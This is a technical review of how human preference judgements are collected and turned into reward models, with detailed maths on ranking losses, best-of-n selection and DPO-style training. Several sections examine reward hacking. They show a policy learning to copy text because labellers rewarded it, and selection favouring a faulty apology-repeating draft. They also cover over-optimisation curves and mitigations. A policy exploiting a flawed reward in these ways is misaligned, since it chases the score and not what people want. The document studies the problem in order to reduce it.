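Letting judges call a pair equal adds no reading and saves them from guessing, but they may disagree about how close two candidates must be to count as equal. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a clear preference. When two judges both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68. Counting a tie against a preference as a full disagreement therefore makes judges look less reliable than they are at telling which answer is better.

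The wording of the tie option also matters. *HREF* let annotators call a tie when two responses were indistinguishable in quality, and they did so 4.9% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let people answer "about the same", and 18% of the judgements the researchers kept were ties. The two studies also used different responses, but "indistinguishable" is a stricter standard than "about the same". A developer who wants comparable answers needs to tell judges how small a difference to ignore.

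### Asking how much better

A judge can also say whether one candidate is slightly or much better. This takes little extra time and helps the developer decide which answers to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response three days later in 73.9% of pairs where they had first answered "much better", and in 58.6% where they had answered "slightly better". These figures come from only 46 and 29 pairs, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" answers to train and test their reward model, which left 291 of 673 clear preferences. A developer who does the same pays for many judgements that go unused.

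Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, tested a finer scale. People watched two videos of a robot serving a drink and moved a 21-position slider towards the one they preferred, further for a stronger preference. The researchers compared the slider with a three-answer question: the first video, the second, or about equal. Eighteen people took part in one experiment, where the robot asked random questions, and 14 in another, where it chose questions by information gain. Each person answered ten questions with the slider and ten with the three-answer format.

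In both experiments, the robot predicted people's later answers better after learning from the slider. People found the slider slightly harder to use, however. Little of the improvement in prediction carried over to the robot's behaviour, and people's ratings of what it had learned to do did not differ significantly between the two kinds of answer. The task may have been too simple to show a difference. In Wilde and colleagues' driving simulations, robots learning from a choice of three answers already reached 94% to 97% of the best possible reward after 20 questions, which left little room for improvement.

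The slider also brings back some of the problems of scoring. One person may push it to the end for a mild preference while another saves the end for extreme cases. Wilde and colleagues' model estimates this habit for each person, but from the same few answers.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response can also leave the final result unchanged. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model, describes a five-point scale running from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. Accounting for strength did not change the models' ranking, but the scale helped annotators feel confident in their answers. A plain preference may be enough when the aim is only to decide which of several models is best.

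CH-Wang and colleagues got more from their annotators by asking what was wrong with each answer. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained on each version paired with the one before it. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1,634, against 1,465 for a model trained on the plain preferences, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The difference also reflects the rewritten text, which plain comparison does not produce, and the researchers acknowledge that some rewrites may not have been improvements.

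### Response time

Recording response time takes no extra effort from the judge. People usually decide faster when their preference is strong, so a quick answer suggests a large difference between the candidates. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which randomly fluctuating evidence for one candidate or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it gets there faster when the preference is stronger. The chance of choosing each candidate still follows the Bradley–Terry model.

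With the threshold they use, the model gives these averages:

| Lead on the Bradley–Terry scale | Chance of picking the better candidate | Deciding time, relative to an equal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The judge almost always picks the better candidate whether its lead is 4 or 6, so the choices alone barely distinguish the two leads. The response time, however, is nearly a third shorter for the larger lead. Response times are therefore most useful for pairs with a clear winner, where the choice reveals least about the size of the lead. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for scores that depend linearly on known features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error with response times grows much more slowly.

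Their experiments support this, but they simulated all the response times with the same model that the method assumes. Even the test based on a real collection of AI-generated images used simulated choices and times. Real judges get distracted and take breaks, which is why CH-Wang and colleagues discarded unusually long times.

Text is also harder to time because the recorded time includes reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in two images as constant, but that the time needed to take in language can depend on the text. In a 419-second comparison, a few extra paragraphs could easily hide a difference of several seconds in decision time. Developers would need to estimate the reading time for each pair, or start the clock only when the judge has finished reading, although she may already have decided by then.

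## Training a reward model from choices, pairs and rankings

Developers train a reward model by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer a person chose. Choices, pairs and rankings each have their own loss, but developers often convert one kind into another, which can change what the reward model learns. Counts in this section are of answers given unless otherwise stated.

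### Three losses

In each case the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model. If the reward model gives the candidates scores s₁ to sₙ, the losses are

choice of candidate i: −ln [e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))]

pair, i preferred to j: −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))]

ranking 1, 2, …, n: −ln [e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))] − ln [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))] − … − ln [e^(sₙ₋₁) / (e^(sₙ₋₁) + e^(sₙ))]

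Developers call the loss for choices a softmax loss and the loss for pairs a logistic loss. The loss for rankings is the Plackett–Luce loss, which adds up one softmax loss for each position in the ranking except the last. With two candidates, all three losses are the same.

Suppose the reward model currently gives draft A a score of 1 and drafts B, C and D a score of 0.

| The manager's answer | Probability | Loss |
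|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to B | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Picks A from all four | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Picks B from all four | 0.17 | 1.74 |
| Ranks them A, B, C, D | 0.08 | 2.54 |

Training on a choice pushes the winner's score up by one minus its probability, and pushes each loser's score down by that loser's probability. If the manager picks A, the upward push on A is 0.52. If she picks B, the upward push on B is 0.83, while A goes down by 0.48 and C and D by 0.17 each. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one. The reward model computes its scores from the text, so training on this choice also affects its scores for other prompts.

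### Splitting a choice into pairs

When the manager picks C from drafts A, B and C, her choice implies that C beats A and C beats B. A developer could split her choice into these two pairs, which statisticians call rank breaking, and train with the logistic loss as though the manager had judged each pair separately.

Splitting a choice into independent pairwise comparisons gives the wrong probabilities. If three drafts are equally good, each should win one choice in three. The split version gives C a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, and does the same for A and B. The missing quarter belongs to circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which a single choice cannot produce. With four equally good drafts, the split version gives each a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/4.

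This mistake gives the manager's choice too much weight in training. For four equal drafts, the softmax loss pushes the winner up by 0.75 and each loser down by 0.25. The split loss pushes the winner up by 0.5 for each of its three pairs, or 1.5 in total, and each loser down by 0.5. Both losses push in the same direction, but the split loss pushes twice as hard, as if the manager had made the same choice twice. For n equal drafts, the factor is n/2. If some questions offer four candidates and others sixteen, the larger sets have too much influence, and any estimate of how certain the scores are will be too high.

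The scores themselves can still be correct, given enough answers. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) uses the fact that, under the Plackett–Luce model, the odds between A and B can be estimated from the questions that one of them won. If A won two thirds of those questions, A should beat B in two thirds of direct comparisons.

This does not work for every incomplete ranking. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), splitting a partial ranking into all the pairs it implies, with equal weights, can leave an error that no amount of data removes. For example, suppose draft A would beat draft B 67% of the time and draft C 67% of the time, and judges name only the worst of the three. Under the Plackett–Luce model, they name B 5/12 of the time and A 2/12 of the time. Splitting these answers into pairs gives A a win rate over B of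 5/7, or 71%, instead of 67%.

A developer can avoid the error by adding up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit the answer. If B is the worst, the order could be A, C, B or C, A, B. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train models that write code. One program ranks above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, so many pairs have no order. On two sets of programming problems, the method did better than the baselines, including one that trained on the separate pairs, and it added less than 0.1% to the training time. Automatic tests supplied all the rankings, and the method trained the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

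### Choices among four

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with the softmax loss in 2019. They had people choose among four outputs at a time, so that people compared more outputs for each prompt they read. The reward model started as a copy of the policy, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a new final layer that produced a score. To limit overfitting, they trained it on each answer only once. They then trained the policy to write outputs that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

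| Task | Answers | Outputs read | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 20,000 | 88% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 20,000 | 86% |
| Summarise a Reddit post | 60,000 | 240,000 | 96% |
| Summarise a news article | 60,000 | 240,000 | 91% |

For the story tasks, a model trained on 5,000 answers did about as well as one trained on 20,000, winning 48% and 47% of direct comparisons. These counts exclude the quality-control questions that the labelling company used to find reliable workers. Ziegler and colleagues note that these questions can easily outnumber the answers used in a short training run.

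The summarisation results show that a high win rate can be misleading. The model had largely learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries. Labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions did not mention copying. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each task.

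Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copied text because that was quick. The reward model then learned this shortcut along with the labellers' preferences. Workers from the same company also judged the final models, so the same bias would have affected the win rates.

People also often disagreed about which output to choose. Two of the researchers picked the same output out of four about 60% of the time, while two paid labellers agreed 38% of the time on cheerful continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Each summary tended to have a different fault, so labellers had to decide which fault mattered most. The researchers suggested asking people to describe a problem instead, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

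For the summaries, the team collected judgements continuously, on outputs from the latest version of the policy. This seemed to give better summaries than using only the original model's outputs. However, by the time the company identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers had already been used in training. The team planned to collect judgements in batches in future.

### Rankings of four to nine responses

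In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used rankings of four to nine responses to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They split each ranking into pairs of responses.

They first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine were used at different points in training. Each response could then affect the reward model in eight separate updates, and the model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

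They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same update. The reward model now had to score each of the nine responses only once, instead of processing 36 pairs. It no longer overfitted, and it predicted new preferences much better. The loss for a ranking is the average over its pairs:

loss = −(the sum of ln [1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred response − score of other response))] over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

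Because of the division, a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four. Without it, the ranking of nine would count six times as much, because it has 36 pairs and the ranking of four has 6. But the division probably gives the ranking of nine too little weight, since that ranking carries about three times as much information as the ranking of four when the responses are equally good.

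The reward model was nearly as accurate as human disagreement allows. It predicted 72.4% of preferences among the labellers whose answers it had trained on and 69.6% among other labellers, while the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If the 72.6% refers to pairs, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.45, which is close to the agreement among Ziegler and colleagues' researchers and well above that among their paid labellers. The improvement may not be due to rankings, because Ouyang and colleagues also screened their labellers and worked closely with them.

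### Whole rankings or separate pairs

Keeping pairs together stops the overfitting, but the loss still treats them as independent. For three equal drafts, it gives each ranking a probability of 1/8 when it should be 1/6. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the estimates from this pairwise loss and from the Plackett–Luce loss both converge on the true scores as the number of rankings grows. With enough data, however, the Plackett–Luce estimates vary less.

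The proof assumes that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the true score is linear:

score = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

Here the φs are known, fixed features of the prompt and response, and training finds only the weights θ. In a language model, this would mean freezing every layer except the last. Ouyang and colleagues could also train the earlier layers, so the theorem does not strictly cover InstructGPT.

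For equally good candidates, the size of the difference can be worked out from how much the number of pairs each candidate wins varies between rankings:

one split ranking ÷ one comparison = 3n(n − 1) / (2(n + 1))

| n | Value of a whole ranking, in comparisons | Value when split into pairs | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 9 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 88% |
| 16 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 84% |

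The share never falls below 75%, however long the ranking. Splitting the ranking loses information because the Plackett–Luce model assumes that a judge sometimes overrates a draft by a lot but rarely underrates one by as much. A last place is therefore stronger evidence than a first place, and only the whole-ranking loss accounts for this. If real judges' errors are symmetrical, the whole-ranking loss could lose its advantage.

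Other work suggests that splitting complete rankings loses little accuracy. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) derived similar error bounds for both methods. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, splitting even gave smaller errors. This does not contradict Zhu and colleagues' variance result, which applies only to large samples.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compared the methods by training simulated robot arms. The vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna judged how close each scene was to the completed task. Each method below used 728 queries to the model per run, and the table gives average success rates over five runs.

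| Answers | Images per question | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four, whole | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split | 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, whole | 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, split | 5 | 89% | 47% | 7% |

The largest difference between whole and split rankings was in the button task with rankings of five. Its p-value was 0.045 before correction for the number of tests and 0.405 after, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Results varied too much between runs for the experiment to detect a difference as small as the formula predicts. Rankings also did not clearly beat pairs, even though the model received twice as many images per question when it ranked four.

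A robotics experiment in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found a clearer advantage for rankings over choices. There, 25 rankings of three options trained a robot's reward function as well as 25 choices among five. This fits the exchange rates for equal candidates, where a ranking of three is worth 2.3 comparisons and a choice among five is worth 1.6.

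Neither experiment measured human effort. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings carry more information than pairs but take annotators more effort. To find out whether the extra information outweighs the extra effort, researchers would have to give people the same number of minutes with each format and train a reward model on each set of answers. No such experiment seems to have been published. Recent theory still measures data by the number of answers rather than the time they take. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026), for example, studies how many full rankings, or how many choices of a winner, a learner needs to recover the true order.

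### Pairing the winner with one other candidate

Many developers keep only one pair from each set of candidates. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses two common versions, which pair the best of n candidates with either the worst or a random one of the others. At n = 2, both are ordinary pairwise comparisons. The analysis assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

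It begins with a simpler case, in which the rejected output is a fresh draw from the policy. The reward model then learns how much selection raises each output's likelihood. If u is the chance that a fresh draft would be worse than a given one, and no single output is very likely, the result is

learned score = (n − 1) × ln u + a constant

The order of the scores is correct, and the gaps between them widen as n grows. The gap between a draft at the 90th percentile and a median one is 0.59 at n = 2, 1.8 at n = 4 and 8.8 at n = 16. Pukdee and colleagues call this gap the margin. A reward model trained on limited data puts two outputs in the wrong order only if its error is larger than the margin, so wide margins make the order easier to learn. When developers pair the best candidate with a random other one, the learned scores approach those of this simpler case as n grows, provided the reward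 model's scores have a fixed limit. When they pair the best with the worst, the scores approach those of a different case, in which the rejected output is the worst of a separate set of n. The order is also correct in that case, and the margins also widen with n.

One disadvantage of a larger n is that the reward model is rarely trained on comparisons between two middling drafts, because the best of sixteen drafts is nearly always excellent. The table shows how often both drafts in a training pair come from the middle half of the policy's range.

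| n | Best paired with a random other | Best paired with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 18% | 6% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.002% |

Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a loss of connectivity, where connectivity is how well the training pairs cover the comparisons the reward model will have to make. Margins grow in proportion to n, but connectivity can shrink exponentially. Large sets should therefore help most when there are few training pairs, because wide margins then make up for poor coverage.

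A simulation confirmed this. Larger sets gave better accuracy when pairs were scarce. From 8,192 pairs onwards, ordinary pairs did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs they beat sets of eight by up to 10%.

The researchers then used real prompts, with responses from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Here 2,048 pairs from sets of sixteen gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. As the data grew, the accuracy from ordinary pairs matched that from the larger sets but never exceeded it, perhaps because the test did not cover all kinds of pairs evenly. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied all the labels and the correct answers for the test, so the experiment does not show how human errors would change the result.

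Developers can also widen particular margins by changing which candidates enter the set. The margin between two outputs grows with the share of candidates that fall between them in quality. In a safety test with sets of four, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to mediocre responses falling between the harmful and the acceptable ones, which a safety model has to tell apart.

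### What sets of sixteen would cost a person

Pukdee and colleagues recommend larger sets of candidates when human labels are scarce. They acknowledge that finding the best candidate then takes more work, but suggest that the extra work can be modest, for instance with images. Text takes more work because annotators have to read each candidate.

| | Sets of sixteen | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
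| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Outputs read | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Answers, if people choose from the whole set | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Answers, if people compare two at a time | 30,720 | 8,192 |

People who choose from sets of sixteen give a quarter as many answers as people who compare pairs, but they read twice as many outputs. If each question goes to someone new, sets also require people to read the prompt only a quarter as often, so they can take less time overall when prompts are long. The two methods take equal reading time when a prompt takes about 2.7 times as long to read as an output. For the tenants' notice, where the prompt takes almost no time to read, sets of sixteen double the reading time. For the ten-minute report with one-minute summaries, they cut it by 46%. These figures assume that people can choose among sixteen texts as accurately as between two, without rereading.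 That seems unlikely, since most of Zouhar and colleagues' translators said they could handle only two or three at once.

The last row of the table differs from the paper, which gives log₂ n as the maximum number of comparisons needed to find the best of n, or four for a set of sixteen. However, log₂ n is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so finding the best takes n − 1 comparisons, or 15 for a set of sixteen. Finding the worst as well takes another seven, because the worst must be one of the eight first-round losers.

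Keeping only one pair also discards information. A person who picks the best of sixteen has judged it better than fifteen others, but the training pair records only one of those comparisons. The softmax loss would use all fifteen without requiring more work from the judge.

### Letting a model pick the best and worst

A model can read the responses and pick the best and worst in place of a person. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) first trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, the policy generated 64 responses, and the preference model compared them in a tournament to find approximately the best and the worst. *West-of-N* then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human pairs and these best–worst pairs.

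Adding the best–worst pairs raised accuracy on unseen human preferences by up to about 2.3%, whereas doubling the amount of human data typically adds about 1%. Part of the advantage may be that these pairs came from the policy that the reward model would later score, while the human comparisons covered responses that this policy was much less likely to generate.

A larger n widened the margin between the paired responses and also made the labels more accurate. With n = 2, the added pairs made the reward model worse, because the preference model had to label every pair, including close ones that it often got wrong. With n = 64, the best and worst responses usually differed so much that the preference model rarely confused them.

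Accuracy improved further when Pace and colleagues kept only the pairs about which the preference model was most confident. But Stiennon and colleagues had found that discarding the less certain human comparisons made their reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset may explain Stiennon's result, and that close comparisons may still be useful when people make them, since people's judgements are a better guide to human preferences than the model's. The human half of Pace and colleagues' training data would also have supplied some of the comparisons between similar responses that best–worst pairs leave out.

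## Using a judgement once or learning from it

When the property manager picks draft C and sends it, her judgement improves one notice, and the next notice needs another judgement. Training a reward model takes thousands of judgements, but the model can then score any number of drafts. Unless otherwise stated, counts in this section are of answers given.

### When a reward model pays for itself

A reward model that handles every new prompt breaks even once it has replaced as many judgements as its training took. If people still have to choose on some prompts, because the model is unreliable there or because someone is checking it, the break-even comes later:

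prompts needed to break even = training judgements ÷ share of prompts that people no longer judge

The table uses the 5,000 and 60,000 judgements that Ziegler and colleagues collected for each style task and each summarisation task.

| Training judgements | People judge no new prompts | People judge 20% | People judge 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 prompts | 6,250 | 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 prompts | 75,000 | 120,000 |

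A manager who sends one notice a week would take 96 years to reach 5,000, so she should simply choose. A software company whose customers send 10,000 notices a day reaches 5,000 in half a day and 60,000 in six days.

The break-even point comes later if we count outputs read. The manager would read a notice before sending it even if a reward model had chosen it, so the model saves her from reading only three of the four drafts. The company makes up for the reading that went into 5,000 choices among four outputs after about 6,700 notices, and for the reading that went into 60,000 such choices after 80,000 notices.

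The reward model's choices also have to be as good as hers. Allowing for her errors, the manager gains 0.73 standard deviations by choosing from four drafts. To match that, a reward model needs nine drafts if its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and about 80 if the correlation is 0.3. The extra drafts take computing time, but nobody has to read them.

A change of task can cancel the saving. Suppose the company's notices change so much after every 20,000 that the old judgements no longer apply. Collecting 5,000 new judgements each time would still cost a quarter as much as having people choose every notice, but collecting 60,000 would always cost more. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, a developer who uses best-of-n selection has to update only the reward model, whereas a developer who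 has trained the preferences into the policy must retrain the policy too. Both need new judgements, so the difference is in the computing needed for the update.

### Searching more drafts than a person could read

A reward model can choose among 1,000 drafts as easily as a person chooses among four. If its errors are random and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the draft it picks will on average be 1.62 standard deviations better than the average draft. A person who made no errors would have to read about twelve drafts to do as well.

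However, a reward model's errors are often systematic, and a larger search finds more of them. Suppose the reward model has learned to score apologies highly, and one draft in 1,000 repeats its apology over and over. The model always gives such a draft the top score, though its true quality is two standard deviations below average. For all other drafts, the model's errors are random and its correlation is still 0.5.

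| n | Chance that a faulty draft appears and wins | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.84 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.98 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.67 |

Selection keeps raising the reward model's score for the winner after it has stopped improving the output. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the problem is general. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit on how far best-of-n selection falls short of an ideal policy is

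shortfall ≤ C/n + √(n × ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary drafts, and C measures how rarely the original policy writes what the ideal one would. As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger set is more likely to contain a good draft. The second grows because selection can make a draft up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error among selected drafts can be up to n times the error among ordinary ones.

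The two terms balance when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). If the reward model's error is eight times smaller, the best n is four times larger and the limit on the shortfall is four times smaller. Huang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, best-of-n selection cannot improve faster than this, although other ways of using the same scores can.

### The curves measured in 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard description of over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, used these to select outputs, and then scored the selected outputs with the gold model.

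They compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy in many small steps so that its outputs score higher. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n selection: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early improvement, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so the gain falls to zero at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 64, the winner would be no better than an ordinary draft once n reached about 890,000. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, reaching zero at 2.7 times the distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results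 up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method does not carry over to the other. The two methods looked more alike when measured by the reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Larger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, while training four times on the same ones did not. For reward models like these, the break-even point is therefore at least about 2,000 comparisons, and a developer with a few hundred judgements would have done better to use each one directly.

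The gold model's labels were all consistent, so the curves show the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

### How much selection a set of judgements supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from m pairwise comparisons chosen in advance, they prove that

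gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pm))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and p is the share of the judged outputs that are relevant to a new prompt. The second limit has a simple explanation. Comparisons between m pairs involve at most 2m outputs and reveal nothing about any others, so the system can at best find the best relevant output among those 2m.

Judgements therefore have steeply diminishing returns. With 5,000 relevant comparisons, the gain is at most 4.3 standard deviations, and with 60,000 it is at most 4.8. If only 1% of the 60,000 are relevant, the limit drops to 3.8, so a small set about the right task can be more useful than a large set about other tasks. These limits are far above what a real reward model achieves, but Aouad and colleagues also constructed a method whose gain grows at the same rate as the limit.

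The rule also suggests that n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, because the allowed KL divergence should grow with log m and the KL divergence of best-of-n selection grows with log n.

Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the best true score on new prompts. With the smallest of three reward models, a curve based on √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log m, 80.3% for √m and 57.1% for a straight line. The square root improved clearly on plain log m only with the larger reward models. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but no people took part, and human errors are less random than this noise.

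### Stopping at the right n

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, average true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction only once as n grows. This makes a peak easier for developers to find. Their HedgeTune algorithm looks for the turning point using outputs that have both a reward model's score and a true score.

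People can judge true quality for this check. The company could take the reward model's highest-scoring draft from a set of 64 and its highest-scoring draft from another 16, and ask people which is better. If the reward model made no errors, the draft from the larger set would win 80% of the time. Two hundred such comparisons estimate the actual win rate to within about seven percentage points, and a rate below 50% suggests that 64 is too many. The check can miss a rare but serious fault, which lowers average quality a lot while barely changing the win rate.

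### Softer and more cautious selection

Soft best-of-n sampling, described in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), picks a draft at random, with probabilities from the Plackett–Luce formula after dividing every score by a temperature. If one draft scores 1 and three others score 0, the first is picked 48% of the time at a temperature of 1, 95% at 0.25 and 30% at 4. At very low temperatures, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n selection. At any fixed temperature, the results approach the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence as n grows, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/n. The temperature therefore limits how strongly the system favours high scores, however many drafts it generates.

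The trade-off is only as good as the scores, and exponential weights still strongly favour an extreme score. If two drafts' scores differ by 10, a temperature of 1 makes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as likely to win. Huang and colleagues instead use weights that rise in a straight line above a threshold. If the two drafts are 1 and 11 points above it, the higher-scoring one is only 11 times as likely to win. With this method, the guaranteed quality does not fall as n grows, and it improves with the reward model as fast as any method's can. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n selection rose and then fell, while accuracy with their method held up.

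Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unfamiliar responses instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike those the reward model has learned to score, so they subtract a penalty from its score. Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no human judgements.

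They tested the method on problems with known answers, using a policy with three billion parameters and up to 512 candidates. The table shows accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
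| Varied reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues trained the network only on school mathematics, yet in the other two tests it chose better without the reward model than with it. On those prompts, the reward model's scores made the choices worse once n was large. The penalty alone picks the most typical response, which probably works well where correct solutions resemble one another but could favour the blandest candidate for a eulogy or a slogan.

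### Building the choice into the policy

Best-of-n selection generates n outputs for every one it delivers. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* describes this as reducing the rate at which a system can produce answers by a factor of n. Developers can avoid generating the extra outputs each time by training the policy to write, on its first attempt, what selection would have chosen.

The simplest way to learn from a judgement is to fine-tune the policy on the winners, so that similar outputs become more likely. With unlimited data this would reproduce best-of-n selection exactly. But when Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, fine-tuned on the best of eight responses, which makes no use of the information in the other seven, the policy barely improved.

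Direct preference training uses both. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss for pairs, but replaces an output's hidden score with

β × log(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the original policy)

Here β is a setting that controls how closely the new policy stays to the original. To score the preferred output above the rejected one, training has to make it more likely relative to the rejected one. This can happen even when both outputs become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then moves to other outputs, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long responses.

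Their own method, BoNBoN, pairs the best of n responses with the worst and works out how far apart they should be. Since selection multiplies a draft's likelihood by n × u^(n−1), where u is the chance that a fresh draft would be worse, the log-odds of the best against the worst should rise on average by

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This gap is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8. BoNBoN trains towards it while fine-tuning on the winners, which stops the winners' likelihood from falling. In tests on dialogue and summaries, it gave higher win rates for a given change in the policy than DPO and a related method. Where those methods reached similar win rates, their responses were sometimes nearly twice as long. A reward model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the tests measure how well BoNBoN copies a chooser, not how good the chooser is.

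Other methods compare whole distributions of outputs. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* penalises the policy for producing outputs that best-of-n selection would rarely return. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) also penalises it for failing to produce outputs that selection would often return. Using both penalties balances a narrow policy that produces only the most likely winners against a broad one that produces the full range of winners.

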